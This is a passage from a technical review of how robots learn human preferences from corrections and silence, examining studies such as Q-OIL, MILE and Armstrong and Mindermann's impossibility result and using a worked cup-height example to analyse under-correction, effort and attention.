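| As printed | 1,411 | 539 |
| Calculated from the printed miss rates | 1,287 | 608 |
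| Calculated with the miss rates exchanged | 1,409 | 567 |

The calculated shares of 7.9 and 4.0 per cent are close to the printed 7.1 and 4.1 if the printed figures are also swapped between the robots. So the researchers may have swapped the robots' labels for both measures. This conjecture doesn't explain why the paper also reports no significant difference between the robots in the share of corrections that were unnecessary, in a sentence that misnames the measure. Either set of miss rates implies a share of about 1 per cent for the poor robot and about a quarter for the good one, a difference that a study of this size should have detected.

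The figures above come from the preprint. In their later summary of the study, Wang and colleagues write that people corrected the more competent robot earlier and sometimes unnecessarily, but they don't mention missed corrections. Of the three findings, only the one about missed corrections depends on the doubtful labels. If those labels were swapped, people missed more failures by the more competent robot, as the researchers originally predicted.

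With either set of miss rates, an uncorrected trial is more likely to be a failure with the poor robot than with the good one, mainly because the poor robot fails so often. The advice to distrust silence about a good robot could still be right in the sense that silence is weaker evidence of success for that robot, but only if the miss rates are swapped. One silence would then multiply the odds of success by about 8 for the good robot and 35 for the poor one, although the good robot's odds start out better. With the rates as printed, the factors are about 32 for the good robot and 9 for the poor one.

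The difference in how far a learner could trust silence did not last, even if the figures are taken as printed. Without the first four trials, the shares were 3.4 and 6.1 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the last 32 trials, the shares were 3.1 and 2.5 per cent.

### Harder pushes were only slightly more precise

The same study tested whether people trade precision against effort. The researchers measured precision by how close the shape was to the right position and angle when the person let go, and effort by the total torque the person had applied. The rank correlation between the two was positive but weak, ranging from 0.01 to 0.18 across the six combinations of robot and motion style. Even at 0.18, effort ranks account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in precision ranks.

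The researchers took this as support for the trade-off. But a person who under-corrects doesn't always produce a positive correlation. The person in the cup example stops 4 cm short after a 16 cm push and 2 cm short after an 8 cm push, so their harder push is less precise. Harder pushes are more precise when people differ in how much they mind the effort, or when one person takes more care on some trials than on others. The study's correlations mix these sources of variation, so they can't show how much people shorten a correction to save effort.

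The task also gave people little reason to stop early, because the arm followed their hands easily. They didn't need to position it exactly, since it moved to the nearest hole by itself after they let go, but Wang and colleagues found that people typically released it very close to the hole they intended. People who have to push a stiff arm or hold it in an awkward position might behave differently.

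### Stepping in when progress stalls

The figures above describe whole trials, whereas *Q-OIL* provides data on the individual moments when people take over. Eight people who were familiar with remote robot control supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, including picking up a can. The 24 runs contained about 200,000 time steps. Participants watched two camera views and could take over with a controller that moved the robot's hand in three dimensions and opened or closed its gripper.

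As the previous section described, people tended to step in after the robot's progress had stalled. This held for every participant, and the researchers turned it into a rule for simulating a supervisor:

P(intervention at time t) = α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

V\* is a score for how good a situation is, which rises as the robot gets closer to finishing the task. The researchers estimated it by training a separate policy to do the task well. The rule compares the present score with the score k steps earlier. If it has risen by less than δ, the robot has stalled or gone backwards, and the supervisor intervenes with probability α instead of β. The researchers set α and β from the rates they observed in the human data. They then tried values of k from 1 to 32 and δ from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the combination that best predicted when people intervened. They used the same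 values for all participants and tasks.

Two other rules served as comparisons. One predicts an intervention when the robot's current action is poor, and the other predicts interventions at random, at the same rate as people made them.

| Rule | Predicted interventions that people made | Human interventions that the rule predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5 per cent | 60.6 per cent |
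| Poor action | 11.4 per cent | 44.9 per cent |
| Random | 8.4 per cent | 8.4 per cent |

The progress rule is the best of the three, but when it predicts an intervention it is wrong more than four times out of five. Silence at a single step is also weak evidence of progress. The random rule's score implies that about 8.4 per cent of the steps in the test data counted as interventions, so the progress rule must have classed about 29 per cent of the steps as stalled. People left the robot alone in 82.5 per cent of the stalled steps and in about 95 per cent of the others. By this reference's arithmetic, silence at one step multiplies the odds that the robot was making progress by only about 1.16.

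Even this result may overstate how well the rule predicts. The paper reports using held-out human data both to choose k and δ and to test the predictions, but it doesn't make clear that these were different data. The protocol may also have encouraged the pattern, since it asked participants to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. People told only to keep the robot safe might have reacted to other things. Still, in a different task with many more participants, Wang and colleagues also found that the history of a robot's motion helped to predict when people would correct it.

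The researchers also tested the rule by checking whether simulated supervisors who followed it would favour the same learning methods as real people. Four people supervised six methods on two of the tasks, in 48 runs altogether. The methods' ranking by final success rate was the same under the progress rule as under the human supervisors, but different under the other two rules. Two rankings of six methods would match exactly by chance only once in 720 times. The match suggests that the rule is useful for comparing methods in simulation. It is much weaker evidence that a robot could use the rule to interpret one person's silence, because the rankings could match even if the rule were wrong about individual interventions.

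### Corrections that did not help

The corrections were also poor. While in control, people chose an action with a higher estimated value than the one the robot would have taken in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases, depending on the participant. On average, actions during takeovers made the rest of the task an estimated 3.16 times as long as the best available action would have, compared with 1.91 times for actions in full demonstrations. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up farther from finishing than when the person took control.

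This is a problem even for the cautious interpretation of corrections, which assumes only that the corrected behaviour is better than what it replaced. Applying this assumption to each action separately would be wrong in 30 to 48 per cent of these cases. Comparing whole paths would be safer, because one wasted movement matters less in a long correction, but the researchers estimate that nearly a third of takeovers made no progress overall.

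Some of these corrections may have been better than the estimates suggest. The estimates come from a policy that learned to do each task in its own way, and people sometimes used another strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. A learned value function can be unreliable for actions its policy rarely tried. The controller could also have made people clumsier than they would be moving a real arm by hand. In the shape-placing study, where people held the arm, their corrections usually ended close to the target.

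### Novices stepped in earlier than experts

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) compared people with different amounts of experience. Their 27 participants supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had moderate experience of AI and robotics, and five had substantial experience of the field or of this simulator. In each tunnel the robot eventually got stuck or missed an unexplored passage. Participants could step in once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to, which ended the run. Until then, everyone saw the same recording of the robot.

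Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, who waited until the robot was closer to failure. Participants' explanations fit this pattern. Novices mentioned visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while more experienced people gave the robot time to recover. One participant with moderate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes found a way out in that time. An experienced participant stepped in but thought afterwards that the robot would probably have recovered if they had been more patient.

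Jiang and colleagues then simulated what the robot would have done after each intervention. It explored more of the tunnels with help from experienced or moderately experienced people than with help from novices or no help, and novices' help made no significant difference. In the tunnel where the robot missed a passage, it did better alone than with human help, because its mistake came near the end and few participants spotted it. Novices still rated their confidence in their interventions at an average of 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8. The moderately experienced group's average was 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered this question.

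A learner that interprets everyone's timing the same way would therefore draw different conclusions from the same robot behaviour. Expert Intervention Learning, for instance, marks a fixed number of steps before each takeover as bad. When a novice takes over, some of those steps might be part of a difficulty the robot was about to resolve. An expert might wait long enough that the trouble began before the marked steps, and the learner would then treat its start as good enough.

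Most participants also said they would rather the robot ask for help than leave them to decide when to give it. Jiang and colleagues describe this preference as strongest among novices, although expertise had no statistically significant effect on it. Someone who expects to be asked may say nothing about behaviour they dislike.

In this study, people who knew more about robots were more patient. In the shape-placing study, people were less patient with the robot that usually succeeded. Both results make sense if people consider whether the robot can still recover, but this is a guess because neither study varied the chance of recovery. A robot in a tunnel can back out and try another route, so someone who knows this has a reason to wait. A robot about to drop a shape in the wrong place has no time to correct itself, so waiting only risks a failure.

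The tunnel study has other limits. Participants with only one intervention had a reason to save it for a serious problem, and experienced people may have understood this better. Only five participants were experienced, and their expertise affected the timing less than which tunnel the robot was in. The analysis also treated all 108 interventions as independent, although each person supplied four, which probably makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is. The shape-placing study made a similar assumption in its analyses of timing and effort, as its researchers acknowledge.

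### People who had no other job

In all three studies, participants had come to supervise a robot and had nothing else to do. They knew the robot's goal, and in the shape-placing study they also believed they were being paid for its successes. These conditions help show how well people judge a robot they are watching, but they remove several causes of silence that would be common at home, such as leaving to answer the door or caring more about dinner than about where the robot put a cup.

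The miss rates are therefore probably lower than they would be in everyday use. Someone who misses 2.8 per cent of failures while watching, but is out of the room for a tenth of the trials, would miss 12.5 per cent overall. That is more than four times as many, without the person being any worse at judging the robot. None of the three studies measured how often people would look away from a robot in their own home, or whether they would still correct it after several months.

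These studies also provide little evidence about tolerance, because the researchers chose the goals. A shape either went into its hole or it didn't, and participants had no personal ideal that a successful placement could fall short of. If a robot carries a cup at 25 cm and a person doesn't correct it, they may be satisfied with that height, or they may want 20 cm but not think the difference is worth a push. To tell which, researchers would need to find out what the person wanted without relying on their corrections.

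## Models of the decision to correct

A learner can model how people decide whether to step in, and then look for the preferences that make both their corrections and their silences likely. This takes into account why a person stayed silent, which a learner ignores if it labels every silence as good or bad. Korkmaz and Bıyık take this approach in *MILE* (model-based intervention learning).

They give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. Someone watching would probably step in, because they expect the robot to break the jar, but would be less likely to bother if the jar were plastic. The decision therefore depends on how bad the outcome would be and on what the person expects the robot to do, since they can't see its next action until it happens.

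### Weighing the gain against the effort

In MILE, the person first thinks of an action a that they would take themselves, which they choose according to the Boltzmann model. They compare its value with the average value of the actions a′ that they expect from the robot, and step in with probability

P(intervene) = Φ(Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) − c)

Q(s, a) is the long-run reward of taking action a in situation s, so higher is better, unlike in Expert Intervention Learning. The number c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. The person therefore steps in half the time when the gain equals c, and more often as the gain grows.

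In the cup example, suppose the person would put the cup at exactly 20 cm, and 100 units of loss count as one unit of value. If they expect the robot to carry the cup at 40 cm, they gain 4 units by correcting it.

| Height the person expects | Gain from stepping in | Chance of stepping in if c = 1 | Chance if c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 4 | 99.9 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 25 cm | 0.25 | 23 per cent | almost zero |
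| 20 cm | 0 | 16 per cent | almost zero |

With c = 1, silence is about 620 times as likely at 20 cm as at 40 cm, so it is very strong evidence that the cup isn't 20 cm too high. With c = 5, silence is only 1.2 times as likely, so it is very weak evidence. Even with c = 1, silence hardly helps the learner distinguish 20 cm from 25 cm, because the person probably wouldn't correct either height.

MILE allows for people who stay silent because stepping in is too much trouble. But c is the same for every correction, so it doesn't reflect how much effort each one takes. Once the person has stepped in, the model assumes they choose their action for its value alone. If they stop at 24 cm because the arm is stiff, MILE treats 24 cm as what they wanted.

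The formula also has no term for whether the person is paying attention. With c = 1, a learner comparing 20 cm with 40 cm therefore multiplies its odds by 620 at every step, even while the person is out of the room.

### Two networks and two losses

MILE trains two neural networks. The policy network estimates which actions the person would take, and later controls the robot. The mental-model network estimates which actions the person expects the robot to take, and is used only during training.

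Neither network calculates Q. Under the Boltzmann model, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, because the denominators cancel:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s)

Here π is the person's policy. If the person is 55 times as likely to move the cup to 20 cm as to leave it at 40 cm, the difference is ln 55, or about 4, which is the gain in the table. MILE can therefore learn from interventions without estimating a reward function.

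For robot arms, which can move by any amount in any direction, training combines two losses, or measures of error, with equal weight:

- The intervention loss compares the predicted chance of an intervention with what the person did, at every step including the silent ones. It adjusts both networks.
- The policy loss covers only the steps under the person's control. It makes their actions more probable under the policy network and leaves the mental model alone.

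If the robot can choose only among a few separate actions, a single loss can model both whether the person intervenes and which action they choose, by treating "no intervention" as one more choice.

A silent step can change the networks in two ways. The policy network may rate the robot's expected action more highly, which treats silence as a mild endorsement. Or the mental model may change, so that the person appears to have expected something better from the robot. The second change could account for cases where someone stayed silent because they misjudged what the robot was about to do. However, nobody recorded what people expected, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their method assumes people have an accurate idea of the robot's behaviour.

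### Tests in simulation and with people

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on a lunar lander and three simulated robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. Every method started from the same mediocre policy and received the same number of interventions. After one round of training, MILE had the best results on all four tasks, tied with RLIF on the peg and with three imitation methods on the lander. In a longer test with the drawer and the peg, MILE matched the expert that supplied the interventions within ten rounds and then overtook it.

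The simulated people in these tests used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in. The results therefore show that the method works well when people decide as it assumes, but they can't show that people do decide this way.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also set c by hand, so it doesn't measure how much any real person minds the effort of correcting. Because the logarithms varied in scale between tasks, they widened the bell curve too, which changes the formula to Φ((gain − c)/σ). For the real robot they used c = 70 and σ = 100. The model then gives a 24 per cent chance of stepping in when there is nothing to gain, and 62 per cent when the gain is 100. This makes silence only about twice as likely when there is nothing to gain as when the gain is 100. They chose the values to keep the predicted probabilities from becoming too extreme, and in simulation they also tuned c so that interventions took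 up less than 30 per cent of the steps.

The real robot had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole with very little clearance. A person watched and could take over with a game controller. After four rounds of three attempts each, the robot trained with MILE succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while robots trained with the imitation methods barely improved.

Ten people then supervised the same task, taking control for about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a separate neural network and a rule that always predicted silence. Wang and colleagues object that MILE's evaluation doesn't establish whether its model reflects how people decide. The objection is a little harsh given the prediction test, but that test only weakly supports the formula itself, because other models of the decision might also have predicted interventions better than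 these two alternatives.

### Inferring a goal from the moment of correction

MILE bases its prediction on the current situation, so it doesn't account for people who wait to see whether the robot will recover. Its networks also receive the three previous time steps, but the stalls that preceded takeovers in the human data from *Q-OIL* were easier to detect over nine steps. Wang and colleagues instead used the robot's whole path up to the correction, to find out whether when a person takes hold of the arm helps show where they want it to go.

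They used the task in which a robot places coloured shapes in holes. For every possible goal, they described the robot's motion by seven features, including how directly it was heading for that goal and how closely it followed a smooth path there. A transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, then predicted how likely a person with that goal was to have stepped in by each moment. Since the method starts by treating all goals as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

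P(goal | time of correction, path) ∝ P(time of correction | goal, path)

A second model used only spatial information. It predicted where the person would let go of the arm from where they took hold of it and the first movement they made, then used that release point to predict the goal. The combined model raised the probability from timing to the power of 0.8 and the spatial one to the power of 0.2, then multiplied the two.

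At the start of a correction, the combined model located the goal better than either model alone, provided that the person had stepped in before the last tenth of the robot's path. When Wang and colleagues included later corrections, it did worse than the spatial model. In those corrections, the person's hand was usually already close to the goal, so its position indicated the goal well. The fixed weights must also have contributed, because the combined model would have been identical to the spatial one if timing had been given no weight. Wang and colleagues had chosen the weights using corrections from the first 80 per cent of the path.

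Timing no longer helped once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually released it very close to the correct hole. For the same reason, the study couldn't test whether timing can reveal that someone who stopped pushing a cup at 24 cm wanted it at 20 cm.

Wang and colleagues' model of when people would step in is more relevant to silence, because they trained it on equal numbers of corrected and uncorrected trials. It predicted corrections better than a version that used only the efficiency of the robot's path, a stand-in for the usual Boltzmann assumption. Removing the robot's distance from the goal as an input improved the predictions for all but the latest corrections. People seem to have reacted more to how the robot was moving than to how far it still had to go.

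### How many people took part

This study and the one on temporal preferences both report 120 participants and cite *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* as the source of their data. But the cited study had 60 participants, who completed 3,840 trials and made just over 1,950 corrections.

Wang and colleagues analysed 7,435 trials and 3,585 corrections. Sixty people with 64 trials each could have produced at most 3,840 trials, whereas 120 people could have produced up to 7,680. The later papers therefore probably include about 60 people whom the original publication doesn't describe, which would make 120 the right number for the later data.

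### Comparing the moments before and after a correction

Wang and Fitzgerald turned each correction into a set of preferences between pairs of moments. As an earlier section described, one kind of pair says that a point on the corrected path is better than the point it replaced. A second kind uses the robot's behaviour before the person stepped in, and assumes that it was getting worse:

V(moment t) > V(moment t + 1), for every moment before the correction

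V is the learned value of the robot's behaviour. Suppose a robot lifts a cup from 22 cm to 26 cm and then 31 cm before the person takes hold of it. The rule ranks 22 cm above 26 cm and 26 cm above 31 cm, which is correct for someone who wants the cup at 20 cm. It therefore treats the silence before a correction as growing dissatisfaction, not approval.

The rule fails if the robot was improving, but too slowly. If the robot lowers the cup from 40 cm to 36 cm and then to 31 cm, and the person loses patience and pushes it down the rest of the way, the rule implies that 40 cm was better than 31 cm. Wang and Fitzgerald also tried a version in which the value rises to a peak and then falls, and the learner estimates when the peak occurred. That version would still get the end of this example wrong.

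Wang and Fitzgerald measured error in inferring the robot's correct destination, where zero is perfect. The steadily falling version scored 0.159 and the version with a peak scored 0.239, both worse than the 0.073 of the point-by-point comparison after the correction. The steadily falling version was the best at predicting how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. They then combined it with the point-by-point comparison, keeping a separate value function for each.

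They compared this combination with MILE-2V, their adaptation of MILE. MILE-2V replaces MILE's two networks for actions with two value functions, one for what the person prefers and one for what the person expects from the robot. It also learns c from the data. The combination was significantly better than MILE-2V at both inferring the destination and predicting when the correction would come.

The study also tested the methods on people whose corrections weren't used in training. MILE-2V became significantly worse at inferring the destination, while the combination showed no significant decline on either task. MILE-2V may have declined because a value of c learned from some people doesn't suit others who are more or less willing to step in, but the study didn't test this.

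These results are limited evidence against MILE. MILE-2V differs from the original method, and Wang and Fitzgerald gave it settings for predicting the time of a correction that they had chosen by comparing their own preference models. More importantly, they trained and tested every model on 876 trials in which the person corrected the robot, so the data included silence before a correction but no trials without one. MILE's main claim is that a learner can also gain information when people choose not to step in, and the comparison doesn't test what a learner can infer from an uncorrected trial.

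Wang and Fitzgerald left out corrections made in the last tenth of the robot's path so that enough of the path remained for comparison. If they started from the same 3,585 corrections, they excluded about three-quarters of them. Their methods may therefore work less well for people who usually wait until the last moment to correct the robot.

### Using corrections as hints

The methods so far try to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. *Q-OIL* reports that people's corrections were often poor, so its learning algorithm instead uses them only to suggest what the robot should try next, and evaluates those suggestions with a separate reward for completing the task.

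The robot receives a small bonus for every step that a person controlled, which makes it more likely to try similar actions itself. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, value spreads backwards from each rewarded step to the steps that led to it, so the robot would learn to value the mistakes that made the person take over.

In the simulations, the bonus was 0.025 per step, completing the task earned a reward of 1, and each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 1 per cent. A takeover lasting 20 steps could therefore add as much as 0.45 to the apparent value of the mistake that caused it, almost half the reward for completing the task.

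Q-OIL prevents this by learning two estimates of value:

- task value = task reward + γ × task value of the next step
- optimistic value = task reward + bonus + γ × task value of the next step

The discount factor γ is 0.99. The robot chooses actions by their optimistic value, but the bonus counts only at the step where the person was in control, because both formulas use the task value of the next step. The robot also imitates the person's actions, with a small weight of 0.1. As people take over less often, steps with a bonus make up a smaller share of the training data, so the bonus has less effect.

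In simulation, the method worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with only one estimate of value got worse as the bonus grew. The method's advantage over others was greatest when the simulated supervisor was least skilled. With a perfect supervisor, most methods learned quickly, including some that simply copied the corrections.

When four people supervised two of the simulated tasks, Q-OIL again learned better than the other methods, with fewer interventions. The researchers also used it to teach a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. They reported success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than with the other methods and almost 30 per cent less human effort, although one person supervised all the training.

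They also used it to improve a large pretrained model that controlled two robot arms. One task was to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, and the other was to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. The rival method learned from the task reward and imitated corrections, but gave no bonus.

| | Rival method | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| **Bottle in backpack** | | |
| Completed the whole task | 0 per cent | 50 per cent |
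| Training steps under human control | 25.2 per cent | 18.1 per cent |
| **Pouring coffee beans** | | |
| Completed the whole task | 30 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Training steps under human control | 23.8 per cent | 10.7 per cent |

The backpack result comes from 30 attempts and is unlikely to be due to luck in the final attempts, though another round of training might have turned out differently. The coffee bean result comes from only ten attempts per method, so a difference of seven successes to three could easily be chance.

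Q-OIL gives silence neither a bonus nor a penalty, so a person who leaves the room doesn't mislead it directly. It can do this because it already has a task reward for success, such as a signal that the pen is in the bowl. But a robot carrying a cup might receive the same task reward for delivering it at 20 cm or 25 cm. If the person always stops correcting at 25 cm, the bonus from those corrections draws the robot towards 25 cm, and the task reward gives it no reason to go lower.

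## Why corrections alone cannot separate standards, effort and attention

A learner can work out a person's ideal from where a push ends if it has information about how much they mind effort, and it can estimate how much evidence their silence provides if it has information about how attentive they are. Usually it has neither, so it has to estimate both effort and attention from the same corrections and silences that it uses to learn the reward.

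### Three people who make the same correction

Suppose a robot carries the cup at 40 cm and a person moves it to 24 cm. On later trips the robot carries it at 24 cm and the person does nothing. At least three people would behave like this:

- Ana wants the cup at 24 cm, and correcting it costs her nothing.
- Ben wants it at 20 cm. His effort weight is 0.25 and his fixed cost is 20.
- Cleo wants it at 16 cm. Her effort weight is 0.5 and her fixed cost is 50.

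Ben and Cleo both stop pushing at 24 cm because going further isn't worth the effort. They then leave the cup alone because Ben steps in only for errors above 5 cm and Cleo only for those above about 8.7 cm. If the robot settles at 24 cm, Ana's loss is zero, Ben's is 16 units per trip and Cleo's is 64.

Many other people would fit too. Anyone with an effort weight of k and an ideal of 24 − 16k cm pushes the cup from 40 to 24 cm, and then stays silent if their fixed cost is at least 256k²/(1 + k). Someone whose ideal is 12 cm, for example, would need an effort weight of 0.75 and a fixed cost of about 82 or more. More trips at 24 cm can't tell these people apart, because they would all stay silent every time.

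A different starting height does separate Ana, Ben and Cleo:

| Robot's starting height | Ana (ideal 24 cm) | Ben (ideal 20 cm) | Cleo (ideal 16 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | moves the cup to 24 cm | moves the cup to 24 cm | moves the cup to 24 cm |
| 24 cm | does nothing | does nothing | does nothing |
| 10 cm | moves the cup to 24 cm | moves the cup to 18 cm | does nothing |

But two more people would match Ben in every row. Dan has Ben's ideal and effort weight but no fixed cost, and he leaves the room after each correction. If he stayed, he would push the cup from 24 cm to 20.8 cm on the next trip. Eve wants the cup at 21 cm, minds neither effort nor stepping in, and stops as soon as the cup is within 3 cm of her ideal. At 24 cm, Ben is silent because of his fixed cost, Dan because he is absent, and Eve because the cup meets her standard. If the cup started at 30 cm, Eve would stop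 at 24 cm again, while Ben and Dan would both push it to 22 cm. That start would therefore distinguish Eve from the other two, but not Ben from Dan.

### What the decision to step in leaves open

The timing of a person's corrections is no more conclusive than their size. In MILE's model, the chance that someone steps in depends on the gain from doing so minus the cost. If they step in 16 per cent of the time, the gain is one unit less than the cost. The robot may be doing exactly what they want, with a gain of 0 and a cost of 1, or it may be carrying the cup 20 cm too high, with a gain of 4 and a cost of 5.

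Comparing several heights helps if correcting the cup takes the same effort at all of them. If a person corrects it 16 per cent of the time at 20 cm and 50 per cent of the time at 30 cm, the gain from correcting is one unit larger at 30 cm, whatever that effort is. The ideal height is then the one with the fewest corrections. However, a seated person may have to stretch to reach a high cup, so that both the gain and the effort rise with height. Their corrections then reveal only the difference between gain and effort at each height. If they seldom correct a cup at 40 cm, they may like it there or may find it hard to reach.

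### Any preference can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem holds more generally. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including skills, habits and biases. The learner observes only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). They assume it already has access to what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation can't help.

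Even then, every reward function R fits, because a planner that produces π regardless of the reward will turn any R into π. Using an earlier result by Everitt and others, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the robot does next, some reward function would make its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible. The start at 10 cm separated Ana, Ben and Cleo only because the example had fixed the form of their planners and left only two numbers unknown.

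An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. For a person who moves the cup from 40 cm to 24 cm, these are:

- They want nothing, and move the cup there out of pure habit.
- They want to make exactly the movements they make, and do so perfectly.
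- They hate exactly the movements they make, and always choose what they hate most.

Each program needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The correct explanation can't be much shorter, because it must produce the same behaviour. Preferring shorter programs doesn't determine the sign of the reward either. If Ben's behaviour fits someone who wants the cup near 20 cm and is fairly good at getting it there, it also fits someone who wants it as far from 20 cm as possible and is equally bad at getting it there. The second explanation only adds two minus signs to the program, so it is hardly longer.

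Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much longer than the absurd ones. They support this by pointing to the detail that a full account of human bias would need and to disagreements between people and cultures about what is rational. The problem with the sign remains even if the conjecture is false. The theorems do depend on a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the right explanation the shortest code.

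People nevertheless judge each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply these beliefs, which the paper calls normative assumptions. In the cup example, modest assumptions are enough. They are that a person wants the same height wherever the robot starts, pushes towards that height, and finds long pushes harder than short ones in a regular way. The theorem shows that corrections can't confirm these assumptions, but it gives no reason to doubt them.

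Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help too. In one of the paper's appendices, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. Someone who could see whether her reasoning used the cards or Bob's manner could tell which goal she has, even though she makes the same decision in both cases. For the cup robot, the equivalent evidence would be whether a silent person had looked at the cup, though the learner would still have to assume that looking means noticing.

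### Learning the biases from data

If the planner is unknown, a learner could try to learn it along with the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated demonstrators moving around a grid where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type had a noise-free version and a version that chose actions according to the Boltzmann model.

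Shah and colleagues used a neural network to represent the planner and tried two ways of training it. One used 7,000 tasks in which the learner knew the reward, then inferred the reward in 1,000 others. The other used no known rewards. It began with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. The table averages the share of the available reward that the learner obtained by acting on what it had inferred, over six demonstrators in each column:

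| How the learner models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes near-optimal behaviour, with exact planning | 96 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Assumes optimal behaviour, with a neural network | 87 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Assumes Boltzmann choices, with a neural network | 75 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 87 per cent | 92 per cent |
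| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 87 per cent | 86 per cent |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the demonstrators' biases. Their results support this for noise-free demonstrators, but when the demonstrators were noisy, both learned planners did far better than the exact one. An exact planner that allowed for the noise might have done better than both.

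One version, which started with neither known rewards nor an optimal planner, predicted 72 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids, more than any other method. Yet acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 3 per cent of the available reward. The exact planner predicted 26 per cent of the moves and earned 98 per cent of the reward. Moves are hard to predict because several are often equally good. This is a practical example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. A model of corrections can therefore be good at predicting when people step in and still be wrong about what they want.

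A robot can use tasks with known rewards to calibrate its model of a person. It could ask Ben to bring the cup to a line at 20 cm, see that he stops at 24 cm, and infer his effort weight. This assumes that he treats an assigned target like one of his own. If he tries harder because the robot asked him to, it will underestimate how much he normally under-corrects. Shah and colleagues similarly assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption. Their method also used thousands of demonstrations, far more than anyone would give a household robot.

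### How much a wrong model costs

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer.

The pessimistic result is that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the inferred reward if people can choose from a continuous range of actions. To prove this, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but is unusually likely to take the actions that appear in the learner's data. The learner attributes those actions to the wrong reward. They consider this case unlikely in practice because the person's quirks have to match the data exactly.

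The optimistic answer requires the probability of each action to depend on the reward in a regular way. As the reward parameter θ changes, the logarithm of the probability must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, so it has a single peak and no flat stretches. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

(2/c) × KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

where KL, the gap between the two distributions, is averaged over the situations the person meets. A better model therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error.

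In the cup example, suppose the learner assumes that corrections scatter around the ideal with a standard deviation of 5 cm, but they really scatter around a point 4 cm above it. The KL term is 4²/(2 × 5²), or 0.32, and c is 1/25, so the bound is 50 × 0.32 = 16, exactly the squared error that under-correction causes. If the standard deviation were 20 cm instead, the KL term would be only 0.02, but c would also be smaller and the bound would still be 16. When people's corrections are very noisy, a model can predict them almost perfectly and still put the ideal 4 cm too high.

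The conditions also exclude much of the difficulty with corrections. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which sets aside the problem of telling Ana from Ben. A learner that allows for the person's absence also violates the curvature condition. If there is a 0.1 probability that the person has left the room, the probability of silence levels off at 0.1 for ideals far from the cup's height, but the condition requires the logarithm of that probability to keep falling more and more steeply.

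In Hong and colleagues' experiments, reward errors shrank as the model of the human improved. One experiment used data from ten people playing a lunar lander game, who often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate these players, then mixed it with a near-optimal player, increasing the network's share to make the model more accurate. Each increase moved the model directly towards how the players actually behaved. A researcher who adds an effort term to a model of corrections cannot be sure of making it more accurate, because setting the effort weight too high can do as much harm as leaving effort out.

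Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead which errors in a model do no harm at all, even with unlimited data. Let f be the learner's model, which turns a reward into behaviour, and g the way the person really behaves. The learner sees g(R) and looks for a reward that would produce the same behaviour under f. One of their standards for success is that the inferred reward must rank all policies in the same order as the true one. If the learner would meet this standard with a correct model, it also meets it with the wrong one exactly when

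g(R) = f(t(R))

for some change t that never alters the ranking. Multiplying the reward by a positive number is such a change. So is adding bonuses whose total is the same whatever the robot does.

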